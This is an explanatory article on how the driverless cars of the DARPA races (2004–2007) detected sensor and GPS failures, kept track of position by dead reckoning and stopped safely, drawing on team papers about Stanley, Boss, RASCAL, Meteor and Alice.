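# How Robot Cars Fail and Stop: Lost Sensors, Unplanned Conditions and Shutdowns in the DARPA Races and Since

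## Robot cars and the three DARPA races

A robot car is a full-size road vehicle in which computers control the steering, throttle and brake, with no person driving it from inside or remotely. Its sensors can break or lose their view, and its designers cannot anticipate every situation it will meet on the road. A human driver who loses sight of the road slows down and pulls over, but a robot car's software has to detect that something is wrong, determine whether the car can still drive and, if it cannot, stop it somewhere harmless. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from three races that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised in 2004, 2005 and 2007.

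The races grew out of Congress's goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles run uncrewed by 2015. Research prototypes at the time often moved very slowly because their software needed so much computation. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the agency chose a cash prize to attract people who had never worked on the problem, and it wanted average speeds of at least 15 to 20 mph over a useful distance.

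### From sensors to steering

The best-documented cars all process sensor data in the same steps. The software uses some of the raw measurements to compute a position estimate, which gives the car's location, heading and speed with a stated uncertainty. It uses the rest to map the car's surroundings. A planning program then picks a path across the map, and a control program converts the path into movements of the steering wheel, throttle and brake. These steps repeat many times a second.

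Stanley, the Volkswagen Touareg that Stanford University entered in 2005, makes a good worked example, because DARPA (2006) printed the team's technical paper at the back of its report to Congress. Stanley's position estimate came from a Kalman filter, a method that predicts where the car should be from where it was a moment ago and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, trusting the more precise measurements more. Three sources fed it, at up to 100 updates a second:

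- Satellite positioning (GPS) gives an absolute location. The corrected receivers on the 2005 cars were generally accurate to better than three feet, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, but overpasses and canyons block the signal, and it sometimes shifts unpredictably.
- An inertial measurement unit contains gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration. It needs no outside signal, but its small errors add up.
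- Wheel sensors measure how fast each wheel turns, and so how far the car has gone, as long as the wheels do not slip.

When GPS drops out, the other two still allow dead reckoning, which estimates position from motion alone and becomes less accurate with distance. Stanley's software also adjusted the width of the permitted driving corridor in proportion to the uncertainty of the position estimate, so that the planner did not treat the corridor's edge as exact when the car's location was uncertain.

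Stanley found obstacles with a separate set of sensors, five lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The lidars scanned the ground ahead, and the software looked for abrupt changes in height of more than 15 cm. The lidar data were accurate but extended only about 25 metres ahead. A car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds at 40 mph, the highest speed DARPA allowed on the 2005 course. The Stanford team judged the range too short for the speeds it needed to win.

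A colour camera covered some of the ground beyond the lidars' range. Its images held no distances, but they contained far more detail than the lidar data. Stanley's software learned the colour and texture of ground that the lidars had just classified as drivable, then searched the rest of the image for similar ground. It relearned eight times a second, which let it follow changes in the desert surface. Radar, which uses reflected radio waves, reached up to 200 metres, but it was so coarse that Stanford used it only for large obstacles.

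The software combined all of this into a grid of cells and marked each one as drivable, not drivable or unknown. Ten times a second, the planner compared possible paths across the grid. It weighed the number of undrivable cells on each path, the clearance to obstacles, the distance from the road's centre, the distance from the corridor's edge and the sideways acceleration needed to follow the path. It also set a target speed, which was lower on rough ground and near obstacles. Twenty times a second, the control program measured how far the car was to one side of the chosen path and steered to reduce that distance. A top-level program switched between driving forward, stopping, changing gear and backing up.

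The car places every lidar, camera and radar reading on the map using its position estimate and the sensor's known mounting angle. If either is wrong, an accurate measurement puts the obstacle in the wrong cell. Scientific American reported an example from the 2005 qualifying round. Something knocked the sensors of IRV, a Jeep with 11 laser scanners, out of alignment, and the Jeep ran over hay bales and caught fire.

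Driving in traffic added programs to the chain. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes Boss, the Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University and its industrial partners built for the 2007 race. Above its path planner, Boss had one program that chose a route through the road network and another that applied traffic rules, such as whose turn it was at a four-way stop. Its model of the world included fixed obstacles and other vehicles, with predictions of where those vehicles would be over the next few seconds. Boss ran 60 software processes to handle the data from its 17 sensors.

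The main sensor was a spinning lidar on the roof with 64 lasers, which measured distances all the way round the car. The cars of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cornell University carried the same type. Radar also played a larger role in traffic than in the desert, because it measures an approaching object's speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) explains that MIT's car, Talos, had 15 radars for this purpose, along with 12 smaller lidars and five cameras. When sensors overlap, one can cover for another, but the software also has to resolve more conflicting readings.

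### The races of 2004, 2005 and 2007

DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, issued in 2003 for the first race, prohibited remote driving and any signals from a team to its car. All computing had to happen on board. On the route, a car could receive very little besides navigation signals such as GPS and commands from DARPA's radio-controlled emergency stop. No team member could touch the car between the start and the finish.

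Each team received the route as a text file on a CD-ROM two hours before the start. The file listed waypoints by latitude and longitude, each with a speed limit and a distance to either side that set the width of the corridor. The corridor could narrow to ten feet, and DARPA warned that in places it might be narrower than the error of satellite positioning, so a car would need other sensors to stay on the route. A car that left the corridor would be disqualified.

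One hundred and six teams applied for the 2004 race. Twenty-one brought vehicles to the California Speedway in Fontana, where DARPA inspected them and sent them round a 1.4-mile course with fixed and moving obstacles. Eight completed it, and DARPA let fifteen into the race. The race started in Barstow, California, on 13 March and was meant to finish in Primm, Nevada, with a ten-hour limit and a $1 million prize, which nobody won. The best car, Sandstorm from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, drove 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course, according to the figures in DARPA's 2004 report.

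DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race on 8 October 2005. 195 teams applied, and 43 of them reached an eight-day qualifying event at the same speedway. The 2.5-mile test course included a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS, so every car had to show some dead reckoning before the desert race. The best 23 went on to a course that DARPA put at 132 miles, and again had ten hours to finish. The course had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees and, near the end, a steep, narrow descent called Beer Bottle Pass with a sheer drop on one side. Five cars finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph.

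The 2005 cars started with information about the desert course. Teams received the route file two hours before the start, and some used that time intensively to prepare. The file held 2,935 waypoints, about 237 feet apart on average. Scientific American described the Red Team's mobile office, where 13 route editors worked through the file segment by segment. Using satellite and aerial photographs and laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of earlier reconnaissance driving, they marked gates, washouts and underpasses for slow driving. The rules allowed this, so people had planned some of the cautious driving by the Red Team's two cars before the start.

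The third race, the Urban Challenge, was held on 3 November 2007 on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA's archived page about the event lists 89 applicants, 35 teams at the qualifying event and 11 in the final. In qualifying, the cars had to merge into moving traffic, keep their lane on a 2.8-mile course with parked cars and a parking space at the end, take their turn at four-way stops and find another way round a roadblock. Only one robot hit a traffic car in eight days.

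Teams got a map of the road network before the final. DARPA gives the date as 1 November, while Fletcher and colleagues say it was 24 hours before the race. Each team received the list of checkpoints its car had to visit only five minutes before the car's launch. The robots shared the streets with one another and with 30 human-driven Ford Tauruses, and they had to obey California traffic law. A staffed chase vehicle with an emergency-stop control followed each robot.

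Accounts differ on how far the cars drove. Fletcher and colleagues wrote that each team's missions added up to 60 miles. Urmson and colleagues also gave 60 miles for the competition as a whole, but put the final at 52 miles. Six cars finished the race, which lasted about six hours. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, a minute ahead of Boss, but the cars had started one by one, and Boss's time was about 19 minutes shorter. DARPA also judged how well each robot had followed the traffic rules, and Boss took first place.

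### How far the races can serve as evidence

The DARPA races are especially useful for studying how robot cars fail because nobody sat in the cars. In an ordinary road test, a safety driver takes over when things look bad, so we can only guess what the car would have done next. In the races, a car that stopped on a hill stayed there because it had no driver to take over. DARPA also published a line on what happened to each 2004 vehicle and a table of the distance each 2005 vehicle covered, and it broadcast the 2007 final live.

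DARPA required teams to write technical papers, which it published, and many engineers later wrote longer accounts in journals. The two kinds of paper deserve different levels of trust. Stanford's paper in the report to Congress was written before the race, so it describes a design and a testing plan but not how the design performed. The study by Fletcher and colleagues is stronger evidence about the collision it covers, because engineers from both cars' teams wrote it together using both sets of logs.

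The sample is small, however. Thirteen cars started in 2004, after two of the fifteen qualifiers withdrew, followed by 23 in 2005 and 11 in 2007. That makes 47 attempts, several of which ended in or near the start area. According to DARPA's table, the 2005 field covered about 1,100 miles in total, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles had roughly a one in ten chance of appearing at all in that race. The cars were also prototypes, many of them built by university groups with little time for testing.

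The races also did not reproduce city conditions. The desert course had no moving obstacles by design, and Urmson and colleagues acknowledged that the urban course lacked pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic. They also noted that three of the six finishers in 2007, the cars of Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, needed some human intervention to complete the course. The description "no driver to rescue the car" therefore applies less strictly to 2007 than to the desert. DARPA's staff sometimes paused a robot before it hit something.

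So the races are good for learning how robot cars fail, and poor for learning how often.

### Four kinds of trouble

After the 2005 race, DARPA concluded that every car in it had been mechanically capable of finishing and that the contest had largely been one of software. Mechanical parts do sometimes fail, however. In 2004 the brakes of Virginia Tech's entry locked in the start area, which ended its race. Sensors and computers fail too, and a sensor that stops sending data is easier to deal with than one that keeps sending plausible but wrong data, as IRV's misaligned lasers did.

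Even when every part of a robot car works, its input can be ambiguous, meaning that the measurements fit two different states of the world and the software has to choose one. TerraMax, a large truck in the 2004 race, repeatedly backed away from bushes beside the road and got no further than mile 1.2. A moving lidar's changing view of a fixed object can also look like motion, so the engineers of Talos, MIT's car in the 2007 race, had its software treat an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. Cornell's car, Skynet, rolled forward at about half that speed, so Talos's software treated it as a fixed obstacle and planned a path close around it, and the two cars collided.

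Robot cars can also fail in conditions that nobody planned for. The Golem Group's car stopped on a steep hill at mile 5.2 of the 2004 course with its engine running and in gear, but without enough throttle to climb. DARPA's one-line account doesn't mention a broken part or a misread obstacle. The most likely explanation is that the team hadn't allowed for such a steep hill when it set up the throttle control.

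A single accident can fall into more than one of these categories. Fletcher and colleagues counted seven contributing factors in the MIT–Cornell collision, including a software bug that had made Talos's lane three metres too wide.

Stopping is the usual response to all such problems, but it can itself cause harm. During the 2007 final, DARPA paused Knight Rider, the University of Central Florida's car, just after it had moved into the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. The officials expected the car behind, the University of Pennsylvania's Ben, to pass in the left lane. But Ben had already checked the right lane for space and begun to merge, so it was now heading for a stationary car. DARPA had to pause Ben as well to prevent a collision.

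## Noticing that a sensor or component has failed

A broken sensor often sends no error message, so a robot car's software has to infer the failure from the data it receives or from missing data. Each of the usual checks engineers use for this misses some faults.

| What goes wrong | What the software can check | What gets past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: no data arrives | A watchdog, here a timer that restarts with every message and raises an alarm if it runs out | A sensor that keeps sending messages with useless contents |
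| Frozen values: the same reading repeats | Whether readings vary by at least the sensor's normal noise, and whether they fit the car's motion | A freeze while the car stands still |
| Late data | A freshness limit, which discards data older than a set age | Old data that received its timestamp on arrival |
| Bias: readings are off by a constant or slowly growing amount | A range check for impossible values, or comparison with another sensor | An error small enough to pass for noise, or one that both sensors share |
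| Partial blindness from dust or dirt | Whether a lidar still gets echoes from the ground where the ground should be | Dirt over the part of the view where the software expects no echo |

### Silence

A timer is enough to detect a sensor that has stopped sending data. A mostly volunteer team from the company SciAutonics, Auburn University and several partners built RASCAL, a small all-terrain vehicle that ran in the 2005 race. Its software ran as separate programs on two laptops. *SciAutonics-Auburn Engineering's Low Cost High Speed ATV* (Daily, Travis and colleagues, 2007) explains that these programs exchanged messages over a protocol that does not confirm delivery. A single message could be lost without any alarm, but a timeout flagged a fault when messages stopped for longer than a set time.

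The right timeout depends on how often the sensor reports. RASCAL's GPS receiver sent five positions a second, and its inertial unit sent 50 measurements a second. If the software waited for three missed messages before reporting a failure, it would need 0.6 seconds to detect a dead GPS receiver. At 11.5 m/s, RASCAL's top speed in the race, the car would cover 6.9 metres in that time. Detecting a dead inertial unit would take 0.06 seconds, during which the car would cover 0.7 metres. A shorter timeout would reduce these distances, but a single lost message could then trigger a false alarm.

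Timeouts also work only if a healthy component keeps sending messages. If a program sends a message only when it finds an obstacle, its silence could mean either that the road is clear or that the program has crashed. Meteor, a Ford Explorer pickup that the US research organisation MITRE entered in 2005, avoided this ambiguity because its programs reported the vehicle's state, the sensor values and the list of obstacles at regular intervals, whether or not anything had changed (Grabowski, Weatherly and colleagues, 2005, *MITRE Meteor*).

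A timeout doesn't identify the broken part. One of RASCAL's laptops sometimes slowed its processor to keep cool, so programs ran late even though every sensor was working. The team had to compare the timestamps on the messages to find out which program was holding up the others.

### What late data costs

Late data can do more harm than missing data, because the software keeps using it. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, when its lidar measures a rock 25 metres ahead. If the measurement takes 0.3 seconds to reach the mapping program, the car has moved 4 metres by then and the rock is 21 metres away. If the program adds the old 25 metres to the car's new position, it places the rock 4 metres too far away. This is dangerous because the car has less room to brake than the map shows.

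Turning adds a sideways error. A car turning at 10 degrees a second changes its heading by 3 degrees in those 0.3 seconds, which shifts the apparent position of an object 25 metres away by another 1.3 metres. That is enough to make a rock in the middle of a narrow track appear to be at its edge.

The remedy is to stamp each measurement with the time the sensor took it and to keep a short history of the car's position. The mapping program can then look up where the car was at that time. Alice, the Ford van that the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered in 2005, worked this way. One program broadcast the position estimate over the van's network, and the software stored recent values and interpolated between them, according to Murray, Burdick and colleagues (2005) in *DARPA Technical Paper*. The method needs clocks that agree, so the engineers of Boss, the 2007 winner, synchronised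 its computers with a custom circuit board that delivered a pulse every second, according to Urmson and colleagues.

Correct timestamps let the software put a fixed object in the right place on the map, but a car at 30 mph still travels 4 metres during a 0.3-second delay. Timestamps help even less with traffic, because an oncoming car at the same speed gets 8 metres closer in that time. The software therefore also needs a limit on the age of its data. If the designers can tolerate a position error *d* at speed *v*, that limit is *d*/*v*. For an error of half a metre, it is 37 milliseconds at 30 mph and a quarter of a second at 2 m/s. A car whose data is arriving late can make the data usable again by slowing down, up to a point.

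A slow sensor causes a similar problem even when nothing has failed. Four of Meteor's eight lidars scanned five times a second and the other four 75 times a second. At 30 mph a car covers 2.7 metres between the slow scans and 18 centimetres between the fast ones. Grabowski and colleagues gave each lidar its own map, so that the fast units' more frequent scans would not outweigh those of the slow units, and merged the maps ten times a second. An object sometimes needed several scans before the merged map treated it as an obstacle. In tests, Meteor occasionally came within 10 metres of an obstacle before the planner could react, so the team added a separate program that worked directly on the latest scans and could steer the car away or stop it.

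### Plausible readings that are wrong

RASCAL had a harder fault in its first qualifying run. It lost GPS in the tunnel, as expected, and drove by dead reckoning for two minutes while avoiding several obstacles. GPS came back just as RASCAL began to steer round a parked car. The receiver reported a position accurate to within 10 cm, but that position was off by about 14 metres (10 metres too far north and 10 metres too far east). The receiver also reported a speed of exactly zero, which crashed the position program and ended the run.

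The crash may have hidden a worse outcome. A Kalman filter weights a new measurement by its stated accuracy. In the simplest case, with one quantity to estimate, the weight is

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the squared uncertainty of the car's own estimate and *R* is the squared uncertainty of the measurement. Suppose dead reckoning was good to 2 metres, so *P* = 4. A receiver that reports 10 cm gives *R* = 0.01, and *K* comes to 0.9975. The filter would have moved the car's estimated position 99.75% of the way to the wrong place. Nothing in this formula tests whether the reported accuracy is true.

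Engineers therefore often add a check before the filter accepts a measurement. The software compares the gap between the measured and predicted positions with the gap that normal errors would produce. Here the gap was 14 metres and the normal spread about 2 metres, so a typical limit of three times the spread would have rejected the measurement. The check misses an error that grows slowly, because each reading differs only slightly from the last and the estimate drifts along with it. It can also reject good data if the car's own estimate is wrong.

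The RASCAL team chose a simpler fix, a few lines of code that ignored these false messages. RASCAL then had to dead reckon for about four minutes after each GPS outage, so its error grew slowly instead of jumping suddenly. It completed its remaining three qualifying runs.

For slower errors, RASCAL's filter estimated the biases of several sensors along with the car's position. While GPS worked, the filter could use it to detect a constant error in other sensors. During an outage it had nothing to compare them with, so it held the last bias estimates constant. When a tyre spun, the speedometer still measured the wheel's speed correctly, but that speed no longer matched the car's. The speedometer's apparent bias therefore jumped, just as it would if the sensor had broken.

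A parked car allows a simpler test, since any change in measured position or heading must be an error. Meteor's magnetic compass drifted by as much as ten degrees while the vehicle stood still, and it needed recalibrating between Nevada and California. A ten-degree heading error would put a car 17 metres to one side after 100 metres, so the team removed the compass. RASCAL carried two magnetic compasses, but its team found them useful only for setting the initial heading.

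The MITRE team ran the same kind of test on GPS, taking 2,500 readings while Meteor was parked. The readings jumped between several clusters instead of scattering around one point. The engineers suspected that metal fences and stands near the qualifying course were reflecting the satellite signals. Meteor's software used a receiver's readings only when signal strength and signal-to-noise ratio were both above set thresholds. These thresholds offered limited protection because a reflected signal can still be strong.

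The thresholds caused trouble in the tunnel as well. In Meteor's third qualifying run, GPS errors corrupted the estimated heading before the signal fell far enough for the software to reject it, and the truck steered into the tunnel wall. The team recreated the situation with a mock tunnel and blocked the signal by putting a foil-covered baseball cap over the receiver. It then made the threshold stricter, so that Meteor switched to dead reckoning sooner and more often. Meteor completed its next three runs, but the software also discarded some GPS readings that may have been good. Making any such threshold stricter catches more faults but raises more false alarms, and the MITRE team could set theirs only by trial.

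Misalignment is a bias in angle that is hard to spot from the lidar data alone. If a sensor turns by one degree, an object 40 metres away appears 0.7 metres to the side of its true position. Meteor's builders mostly tried to prevent misalignment. They took the guards off the headlights, which they considered expendable, so that a collision would not push the sensors out of line. The software also slowed the truck when it measured heavy vibration, partly to protect connectors and disk drives.

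### Alice and the loss of two sensors

Caltech was one of the few teams that wrote down in advance how many failures their car had to survive. Murray and colleagues list a requirement that the car, Alice, operate from dawn to dusk in dusty conditions with one computer failure and two sensor failures.

Any of the computers in the robot van Alice could send commands to the steering, throttle and brake over the network, so control did not depend on one machine. The team also planned an extra brake cylinder that would stop the van if the power failed. According to the lecture slides *Case Study* (Murray, 2006), the software restarted crashed programs automatically. The program that operated the steering, throttle and brake also checked whether the van was working properly, and paused it if not.

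The computers were not all interchangeable, however. Murray's slides show that the programs for merging the sensor maps and planning the path both ran on the van's only four-core machine. Programs that needed no special hardware could run on any of the computers, but it's unclear whether one of the slower servers could have done this work fast enough.

The race then tested the sensor requirement fairly directly. Alice had five lidars, two of them for medium range, and Murray reports that the mid-range units stopped working. The van then had to rely on one lidar aimed about 35 metres ahead and another aimed about 3 metres ahead. Alice left the course, mainly because of a position error after it lost satellite signals, and Murray lists the failed lidars as a further factor.

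So Alice lost about as many sensors as the specification allowed, and the loss still mattered. The specification set only the number of sensors that could fail, and these failures left the van without a lidar view of the ground between 3 and 35 metres ahead. At the team's planned average speed of 25 mph, the van would take nearly three seconds to cross that gap. During that time the map has to keep track of obstacles using the van's position estimate, which was wrong. If the long-range lidar missed a low object, lidar could not detect it until it was 3 metres ahead, about a quarter of a second before the van reached it. Two pairs of stereo cameras could cover some of the gap, so these figures describe the worst case. A better requirement would have specified the areas and distances that the car must still be able to observe after any two failures.

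### Spare sensors that fail together

The case for spare sensors rests on multiplying their failure probabilities. If each of two lidars fails in one race out of 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in one race out of 10,000. But if a tenth of each lidar's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail in about one race out of 1,000, or ten times as often. A third lidar vulnerable to the same cause would hardly reduce that rate.

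RASCAL's designers separated the programs for position and steering, which the car needed to drive, from the obstacle sensors, which they treated as optional. If every obstacle sensor failed, RASCAL was meant to keep driving on GPS and inertial data alone, at no more than 2 m/s. The team judged that a collision at that speed would not do heavy damage and that the car could still make progress. Sixteen miles into the course, RASCAL lost all its lidar data, and soon afterwards all data about its own position and motion. It went off the road and officials had to stop it, which ended its race.

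Both groups of sensors connected to the laptops through USB hubs, which Daily and colleagues suspect either lost power or overheated. The plan for blind driving depended on still having position data after the obstacle sensors failed, but the shared wiring meant that one fault could cut off both. The team was more careful with the emergency stop, wiring it directly into the power supply and the throttle and brake motors so that a computer failure could not disable it.

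Duplicate sensors can also go wrong together because they share the same surroundings. The MITRE team worried that fine desert dust would stick to Meteor's lidars, but repeated tests showed no loss of performance, so the team decided to ignore the problem. Airborne dust turned out to matter more. Meteor started last in the race, as the wind was picking up, and its lidars registered dust clouds as solid objects. The truck slowed, swerved or stopped 10 to 20 times, continuing each time once the dust had passed. The diversions gradually pushed it off course and into weeds that looked impassable to its sensors, and it stopped for good 1.1 miles from the start.

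Meteor had eight lidars, but a dust cloud reflects laser light from any of them. The team had considered cameras and radar in the spring, but when it finalised the sensors in July, it dropped any system it did not trust enough. That was a reasonable choice for a team with less than a year to build a car, but it left Meteor with no other type of sensor that could check whether an obstacle was solid.

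A blocked lidar can cause the opposite error. Meteor's software treated a run of readings at maximum range as open space, and its map cleared cells faster than it filled them. A lidar that reported maximum range because dirt blocked its echoes would therefore have looked much like one pointed at an empty lakebed. The usual defence is to check for ground echoes, since a lidar that points down at the road should nearly always get some. But ground echoes also disappear at the edge of a cliff, so the software should respond cautiously even before it identifies the cause.

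Software can also make one sensor's readings depend on another's. Two of Meteor's lidars scanned vertically to measure the shape of the ground ahead, and the software used their measurements to discard the horizontal lidars' readings of bare ground. If a vertical lidar's readings had made an obstacle look like rising ground, the software would have discarded the horizontal lidars' correct readings of it. The team guarded against this by treating any rise steeper than 15 degrees as an obstacle. The steepest road the team had measured in testing sloped at 9 degrees.

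Sensors of different types avoid many of these shared causes but are harder to compare. RASCAL had four lidars and a pair of stereo cameras. On the qualifying course, only the cameras detected the hay bales, which were too low for the lidars. At the tunnel entrance, only the lidars detected an obstacle, because the camera software was designed to detect objects less than a metre wide. Every sensor was working as designed, but a simple comparison would have reported a fault at both places. If the lidars had failed, the cameras would not have replaced them at the tunnel.

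Boss's sensors overlapped more, so it could rely more on comparing them. Its software accepted a report of a moving vehicle only if the spot was near a road and the latest obstacle map also showed something there. Requiring this agreement removed many false radar echoes, but the software could also drop a real vehicle from its list if the sensors used to build the map missed it.

### Detecting a fault without knowing its cause

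Two years after Boss won, Urmson and colleagues listed diagnostics among the unsolved problems of autonomous driving. They wrote that a vehicle has to determine when it is fit to drive, and that some sensor and operating faults are very difficult to detect and diagnose reliably. They gave no examples, but the 2005 teams' reports contain several.

A moving car has perhaps a second to look for the cause of a failure, while the engineers in the following cases had days or months. From recordings of the race, the RASCAL team could establish with fair certainty which data had disappeared, but it could only guess what had gone wrong in the USB hubs. The MITRE team could not analyse why Meteor veered off in a slow loop during its second qualifying run, because the log files were empty. It also did not find out why the parked truck's GPS readings were smeared along a line running roughly south-southeast.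 Murray's slides record that Alice's mid-range lidars stopped working but give no reason.

This supports the Boss team's view on diagnosis more than its view on detection. RASCAL's lidar data stopped arriving, which a timeout can detect within a fraction of a second, whatever had happened to the hubs. The false GPS position is better evidence that detection can be hard, because the messages arrived on time and reported high accuracy.

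Some designs responded to a fault's effect without having to identify its cause. Caltech defined a fault as any state in which its van, Alice, did not perform as intended, and grouped faults by their effect on the van. If Alice was pushing against a barbed-wire fence that its sensors could not detect, the supervising program only had to recognise that an unseen obstacle was blocking the way. It did not have to determine whether the wire was too thin or a lidar had failed. Murray and colleagues were still developing this system in late August 2005, less than six weeks before the race. According to Murray's slides, Alice was relying on it heavily by the first qualifying run, even in ordinary driving.

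Boss handled short dropouts similarly. At a four-way stop, its software kept treating a stop line as occupied for a moment after the waiting car vanished from the sensor data. A brief gap therefore did not change whose turn it was, and the software did not have to identify which sensor had caused the gap. The method works only for short gaps, because a car that has driven off also disappears from the stop line.

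Monitoring effects delays detection. Alice's supervising program could register the fence only once the van was pushing against it. That delay may be acceptable at walking pace, but a car at 30 mph needs the earlier warning that sensor checks can give.

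## Keeping track of position when satellite signals fail

A car can lose its satellite position while every component on board is working. The 2007 race included long stretches without GPS reception, according to *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (2008) by McBride, Ivan and colleagues, who entered a Ford pickup. During an outage, the car has to keep driving with its remaining sensors. When the signals return, the software has to determine how much weight to give the new position readings. In 2005, Caltech's van Alice got through an outage but hit a concrete barrier as the signals returned.

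### Blending fixes with motion data

For a car's position along a straight road, a Kalman filter's prediction and correction take only a few lines of arithmetic. In the prediction step, the software adds the distance the car has just travelled to the old position. It also adds a small amount to *P*, the squared uncertainty of the estimate, because no measurement of movement is perfect. The correction step uses the weight from RASCAL's case, *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*), where *R* is the squared uncertainty of the satellite fix:

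new position = predicted position + *K* × (fix − predicted position)

new *P* = (1 − *K*) × *P*

Suppose the prediction and the fix are both accurate to 0.5 metres, and the fix is 0.4 metres ahead of the prediction. *P* and *R* are then both 0.25, so *K* is one half and the estimate moves forward by 0.2 metres. Its uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.35 metres because it now combines two sources of information.

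Predictions far outnumber corrections. Alice's inertial unit delivered 400 measurements a second, while its two GPS receivers delivered 2 and 10 fixes a second, according to *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation*, a 2006 doctoral thesis by Cremean, one of the van's engineers. The filter on such a car also tracks several quantities together, including height, speed and the three angles that describe which way the car points and leans, so a fix can correct quantities that GPS doesn't measure. If successive fixes fall to the left of the prediction while the car is moving, the most likely reason is a heading error, and the filter adjusts the heading as well as the position.

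### How fixes go wrong

Total loss is the easiest failure to detect, because the fixes stop or the receiver reports that it has none to give.

Jumps in the reported position are more awkward, since they happen even when the receiver is working properly. Murray puts them at 20 to 100 cm, as the satellites move overhead. A metre matters on a narrow track, and a jump also spoils the map, because lidar readings taken before and after it put the same rock in two places. Team Overbot's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005), which describes a six-wheeled Polaris Ranger, states that the real job of the positioning program was to smooth out such anomalies so that map updates would line up.

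The receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal. A reflected signal takes a longer path, so the satellite seems further away than it is and the calculated position is wrong. MITRE's engineers suspected that a metal fence had reflected the signals reaching Meteor.

A receiver with a few weak signals may still deliver a position fix with a large stated error. The stated error can be accurate, but knowing the car's position only to within several metres is nearly useless for staying on a dirt road. RASCAL's receiver instead reported a large error as a tiny one. A filter that accepts stated errors without checking them shifts its position estimate too far in response to such a fix, but hardly shifts it when the stated error is large.

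### How fast dead reckoning drifts

Without satellite fixes, the filter can only predict the car's position, and the error grows. Errors in heading usually matter most. If the heading estimate is wrong by 1 degree, the car will be 1.75 metres to one side of where its software places it after 100 metres, and 8.7 metres after 500. A wheel sensor that reads 1% too high adds an error of only 1 metre per 100 metres. On a straight road, that error is along the direction of travel and does little harm before the next bend.

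A position estimated from inertial data alone can drift even faster, because the software has to add up acceleration twice to get distance. A constant error *a* in acceleration becomes a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. Cremean lists the error of Alice's accelerometers as 0.3 to 3 thousandths of the acceleration due to gravity. Uncorrected, that would put the position off by 1.3 to 13 metres after half a minute, and four times as much after a minute. Wheel data prevents most of this growth because it gives speed directly.

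The filter can also understate its error. Suppose the designers assume that each second of dead reckoning adds a random error of about 20 cm. Random errors partly cancel, so after a minute the filter would report an uncertainty of roughly 1.6 metres. But if the 20 cm comes from a slightly wrong heading, the errors all point the same way and add up to 12 metres. Estimating constant errors separately, as RASCAL's filter did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

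Team Overbot measured an error of 2 to 4 metres per 100 metres travelled when its vehicle used dead reckoning on pavement with a magnetic compass and a driveshaft sensor. A heading error of one to two degrees would produce this much drift. The team considered dead reckoning valid for only about 50 metres.

### Narrowing the corridor

During a satellite signal outage, Overbot's software calculated a radius within which the vehicle probably was and subtracted it from the width of the permitted corridor. As the outage went on, the radius grew and the planner had to keep the vehicle further from the corridor's edges. Once the radius became too large, the vehicle shut down.

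Cremean's summary of the 2005 route file gives a median distance of 6 feet (1.8 metres) from the centreline to the edge of the corridor. At Overbot's rate of drift, the position error would reach 1.8 metres after 46 to 91 metres of driving, before any allowance for the width of the vehicle. In the qualifying round's 100-foot tunnel, the error would have grown by 0.6 to 1.2 metres, so the vehicle could probably have come out still inside the corridor, but a long canyon would have stopped it.

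Team Overbot's paper dates from August 2005, before the race, so the case for the rule rests on its logic. That logic is good because the car becomes more cautious as its position becomes less certain, and it has a definite point at which to stop. The rule may stop a car that would have been fine. A more serious weakness is that it works only if the calculated radius does not understate the error. If a filter underestimates its error, the corridor stays too wide and the car keeps driving in the wrong place.

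### Alice's last two minutes

Alice's position estimate had already drifted in its first qualifying run, so far in the tunnel that the software placed the van outside the corridor. The software was programmed to reverse when the van left the corridor, so Alice reversed several times and backed out of the real one. DARPA paused it after it had cleared 21 of 50 gates. Cremean traces the drift partly to poorly calibrated gyroscopes and partly to the lack of distance measurements from the wheels.

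The team then added what Cremean calls zero-speed corrections. When the van is standing still, any speed in the estimate must be an error, so the filter can remove it. Alice finished its other three qualifying runs, but slowly, because it kept stopping to make these corrections. If a returning GPS fix was too far from the estimate, the supervising program would halt the van until the two agreed.

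On race day Alice left the start at 9:03. Both mid-range lidars failed about four minutes later, and the software reset them repeatedly without success. The van kept driving, and about 30 minutes into the race it passed under high-voltage power lines. Interference from the lines, and possibly from electronic equipment in the nearby vehicle pits, disrupted the GPS signals, so the van's position estimate depended mainly on the inertial unit.

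A minute later, Alice approached a stretch of road lined with concrete barriers. New satellite fixes put the van about 4 metres from its estimated position. The software correctly stopped the van. It also cleared the obstacle map, because obstacles recorded while the position estimate was drifting would have appeared as a blur.

The new fixes, however, came with large error estimates, so the filter gave them little weight and the position estimate moved towards them slowly. After a few seconds, the software's check indicated that the position estimate had settled, and the supervising program let the van drive. The position estimate was still wrong, and it kept drifting eastward as Alice drove.

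The estimated heading was wrong too. Cremean worked out from where the short-range lidar had placed the barriers that the van was driving about 8 degrees west of south during roughly its last five seconds. The position estimate showed it moving only about 2 degrees west of south, almost straight down the corridor. At 6.3 m/s, the speed at which Alice hit the barrier, a 6-degree difference adds up to about 3 metres sideways in five seconds.

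The long-range lidar detected the barriers, but the software used the faulty position to map them, so they appeared to one side of the van's path. The failed mid-range units had left a gap in the lidar coverage, which may have been longer than Murray's slides suggest, because Cremean's list of sensors has the long-range unit aimed 50 metres ahead instead of 35. When the short-range lidar detected the barrier from about 3 metres away, the map showed two parallel rows of barriers where the road had one. The van would reach the barrier in half a second, and even firm braking at 5 m/s² would have needed 4 metres to stop it.

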